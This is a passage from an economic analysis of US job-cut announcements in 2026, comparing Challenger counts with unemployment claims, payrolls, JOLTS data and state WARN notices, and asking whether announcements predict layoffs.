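The remaining job cuts came at different times. GM's layoffs took effect in early January, while Dow expected to finish its cuts at the end of 2027. Amazon employees in Washington state were due to lose their jobs in the spring, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Plans 2,200 Job Cuts in Washington State*. If the January total were spread evenly over a year, it would be about 9,000 cuts a month, or half a percent of normal monthly layoffs.

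Transportation had the most announced cuts of any industry in January, but layoffs in transportation, warehousing and utilities fell by 55,000 from December, a statistically significant drop.

Employers laid off about 17.1 million people in the first ten months of 2026, 4% fewer than in the same months of 2025, while announced cuts fell by 44%. The layoff rate in October was 1% of employment, near its historic low, according to *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026).

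### Unemployment claims, payrolls and the unemployment rate

Weekly unemployment claims rose just as the January announcements were making news. Wallace reported that about 231,000 people filed first claims in the week ending January 31, up 22,000 from the week before. But claims had been near two-year lows earlier in the month. The economist Samuel Tombs attributed those lows to weak holiday hiring, which had left fewer temporary workers to lay off in January.

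The January plans can't explain much of the increase, because most of the people affected at UPS and Amazon were still on the payroll. The increase also didn't last, and the four-week average of claims fell from 220,500 to 215,750 in February, according to Trading Economics' *Job Layoffs and Discharges*.

Payroll employment doesn't follow the announcements from month to month. January had the most announced cuts of the year and also the third-largest gain in jobs. Payrolls fell by 156,000 jobs in February, but most of the UPS drivers who took buyouts weren't part of that drop because they didn't leave until April. Employment had more than recovered by the end of March.

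Job growth was still weak for the year as a whole. Employers added an average of 71,000 jobs a month through November, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026). Estimates for recent months may be revised again. When the government released the November figures, it lowered its estimates for September and October by 78,000 jobs, PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reported.

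The fall in unemployment from 4.3% to 4.0% makes the job market look stronger than it was. The rate counts only people who have a job or are looking for one, and that group's share of the adult population fell from 62.1% in January to 61.8% in November. Immigration had also nearly stopped, so the economy needed fewer new jobs to keep unemployment steady. The economist Dean Baker told Xinhua that by most estimates an average of 47,000 new jobs a month was enough.

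These figures rule out a large national wave of layoffs after January, but they can't show how many of the 108,435 planned cuts were made. A company can make all its planned cuts while others hire more people than it lays off.

### Do announcements predict layoffs?

Menzie Chinn, an economist who writes Econbrowser, tested this in February 2026 using quarterly data. He seasonally adjusted the Challenger series with the Census Bureau's X-13 method. His chart of announcements and JOLTS layoffs was inconclusive, so he ran a Granger causality test that excluded the pandemic period.

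This test checks whether past announcements and past layoffs together predict layoffs better than past layoffs alone. Despite its name, it doesn't show that one thing causes another.

Chinn found that announced cuts help predict layoffs. The result was significant at the 1% level, meaning that one at least this strong would occur less than 1% of the time if announcements had no predictive value. He concluded that "we should expect rising layoffs going into 2026".

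That forecast was mostly wrong. Announced cuts had risen 29% between the third and fourth quarters of 2025, much more than usual for the time of year. Layoffs then rose only from 5.22 million in the fourth quarter to 5.24 million in the first quarter of 2026, a change far too small to be meaningful. They fell to 5.21 million in the second quarter and 5.11 million in the third.

One wrong forecast doesn't refute a relationship that holds on average over many years. Chinn's post reports whether announcements have predictive value, but not how much layoffs tend to rise after a given increase in announced cuts, so the effect could be real but too small to be useful in any particular quarter. The late-2025 increase came largely from UPS and Amazon, and plans at two companies are weak evidence of what thousands of other employers will do.

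WARN notices are probably a better guide to near-term layoffs because they come shortly before the job losses. In *Advance Layoff Notices and Aggregate Job Loss*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, Krolikowski and Lunsford (2024) collected about 75,000 notices from 33 states, with records for many large states going back to the 1990s. They totaled the workers affected in each state and month and found that increases predicted more unemployment claims and a higher unemployment rate.

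They also forecast national unemployment for past months, using roughly the information available at the time. Adding WARN notices made the forecasts more accurate. An earlier Cleveland Fed article, *Using Advance Layoff Notices as a Labor Market Indicator*, found that the notices seemed to give the strongest signal one month ahead.

### Why the state totals mislead

The January totals for Georgia and Washington state mostly reflect where UPS and Amazon have their headquarters. The UPS plan accounts for 30,000 of Georgia's 31,415 announced cuts.

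Nobody has published how many of the UPS cuts were in Georgia. The state has about 3% of the US population, and the same share of the cuts would be roughly 1,000 jobs. The real number could be higher because UPS is based there.

The evidence is better for Washington State, because Amazon had to file notices there. The state's list, collected by WARN Firehose (2026), shows 2,198 layoffs at Amazon and another 401 from closures. The Olympian reported the same numbers and said the 401 came from closing Amazon's Fresh and Go stores. Halverson, in The Seattle Times, reported that all 2,198 layoffs were in the Seattle area.

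Only about 14% of Amazon's 16,000 corporate cuts were therefore in Washington. If Challenger recorded all 16,000 in Washington, it misplaced about 13,800 that were in other states or countries.

All the WARN notices filed in Washington that month covered an estimated 3,502 workers, according to WARN Firehose's *Washington Layoffs* (2026). Challenger's total for the state was 19,526, more than five times as many. Challenger overstated the number of planned layoffs, but both counts were about seven times as high as a year earlier, so Washington did see a sharp increase.

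In New Jersey, where no huge layoff plan distorted the total, the two sources' counts were much closer. Employers notified the state of 1,980 job cuts in January, according to a Patch article quoted in the DNC's *ICYMI* (2026), and Challenger counted 1,666.

The headline of that press release, from the Democratic National Committee, said that more than 100,000 Americans "Lost Their Jobs in January", but the national total counts planned cuts, not jobs already lost.

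Layoffs too small to affect national figures can still hurt a city. Technology layoffs had pushed unemployment in the Seattle area to 5.1% by the time Amazon announced its January cuts, according to OPB's *Amazon lays off 16,000 employees in major reduction of force* (2026). Amazon had laid off more than 2,300 people in the region in October.

### Announced cuts after January

Employers announced more job cuts in January than in any other month of 2026. May had the second-highest total, and July's was the lowest in two years. Only January, May and November had more announced cuts than the same month of 2025.

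Employers announced 692,510 cuts through November, 41% fewer than a year earlier and the fewest for that period since 2023, according to Blumenfeld. January accounted for 16% of them.

Most of the decline came from the federal government. In 2025 Challenger attributed 293,753 cuts to DOGE, which made up 61% of the difference between the two years. Without those cuts, the total would still have fallen by 21%.

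Transportation cuts were up 172% through November from a year earlier, but about two-thirds of them were announced in January. Without the UPS plan, the industry would have announced 15,685 cuts, 7% fewer than the 16,777 in the same months of 2025.

Even the 172% increase may largely result from how Challenger classified UPS's job cuts. UPS cut tens of thousands of jobs in 2025, too many to be included in Challenger's transportation total for that year. Challenger probably counted them under warehousing, which had about 93,000 cuts through November 2025. More than half of those came after July, and Georgia's total also jumped late in the year, which is consistent with Challenger adding a large UPS entry in the fall.

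If so, moving one company between categories accounts for part of the rise in transportation cuts and part of the 77% fall in warehousing cuts. Cuts in the two industries combined fell by about 39%, almost the same percentage as the national total.

### Did January show that employers were pessimistic?

Andy Challenger said most of the January plans were made at the end of 2025, which meant employers were "less-than-optimistic about the outlook for 2026".

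Other evidence from that winter supports him. Job openings had fallen to 6.54 million by the end of December, the lowest since September 2020. Heather Long, chief economist at Navy Federal Credit Union, told Wallace that uncertainty over tariffs and immigration policy was weighing on hiring plans.

The cuts themselves are weaker evidence. UPS and Amazon accounted for 42% of them, and both were finishing job-cut programs from 2025. On the day UPS announced its cuts, it forecast higher revenue for 2026 than analysts expected.

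Challenger also reported that employers announced plans to hire only 5,306 people in January, the fewest for that month since it began tracking hiring plans in 2009. That figure excludes most hiring because very few companies announce it when it's routine. Employers actually hired about a thousand times as many people that month.

January's hiring plans are also a poor guide to the rest of the year. The previous January low was 5,376 planned hires, in 2024, according to the monthly table from Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Employers announced 769,953 hires in all of 2024, far more than the 507,647 in 2025, when the January figure was slightly higher.

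Hiring plans recovered in 2026 as well. From January through July, employers announced plans to hire 107,500 people, up 25% from a year earlier and the most for those months since 2023, according to the July report from Challenger, Gray & Christmas. By the end of November, the increase had grown to 36%.

That 36% increase in hiring plans needs some caution because the total depends heavily on temporary holiday jobs. Of the 497,151 hires announced through November 2025, 372,520 were seasonal, according to Real Estate In-Depth's *November Job Cuts Worst Since 2022* (2025). Nearly nine-tenths of the 2026 increase came after July, when employers announce most of their holiday hiring. The increase is also measured from the lowest total for those months since 2010. It brings hiring plans to about 676,000, still 11% below the total at the same point in 2024, according to Blumenfeld's figures.

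Job openings are a better test because JOLTS covers ordinary vacancies at employers of every size. Openings rose from 4.0% of all jobs, filled and unfilled, in December 2025 to 4.6% in October 2026, the highest rate since May 2024. The monthly hiring rate barely changed, from 3.3% in January to 3.4% in October.

Andy Challenger was therefore probably right that many employers were cautious at the start of 2026. But that caution showed up mainly in slow hiring, and employers were advertising more jobs by the fall.
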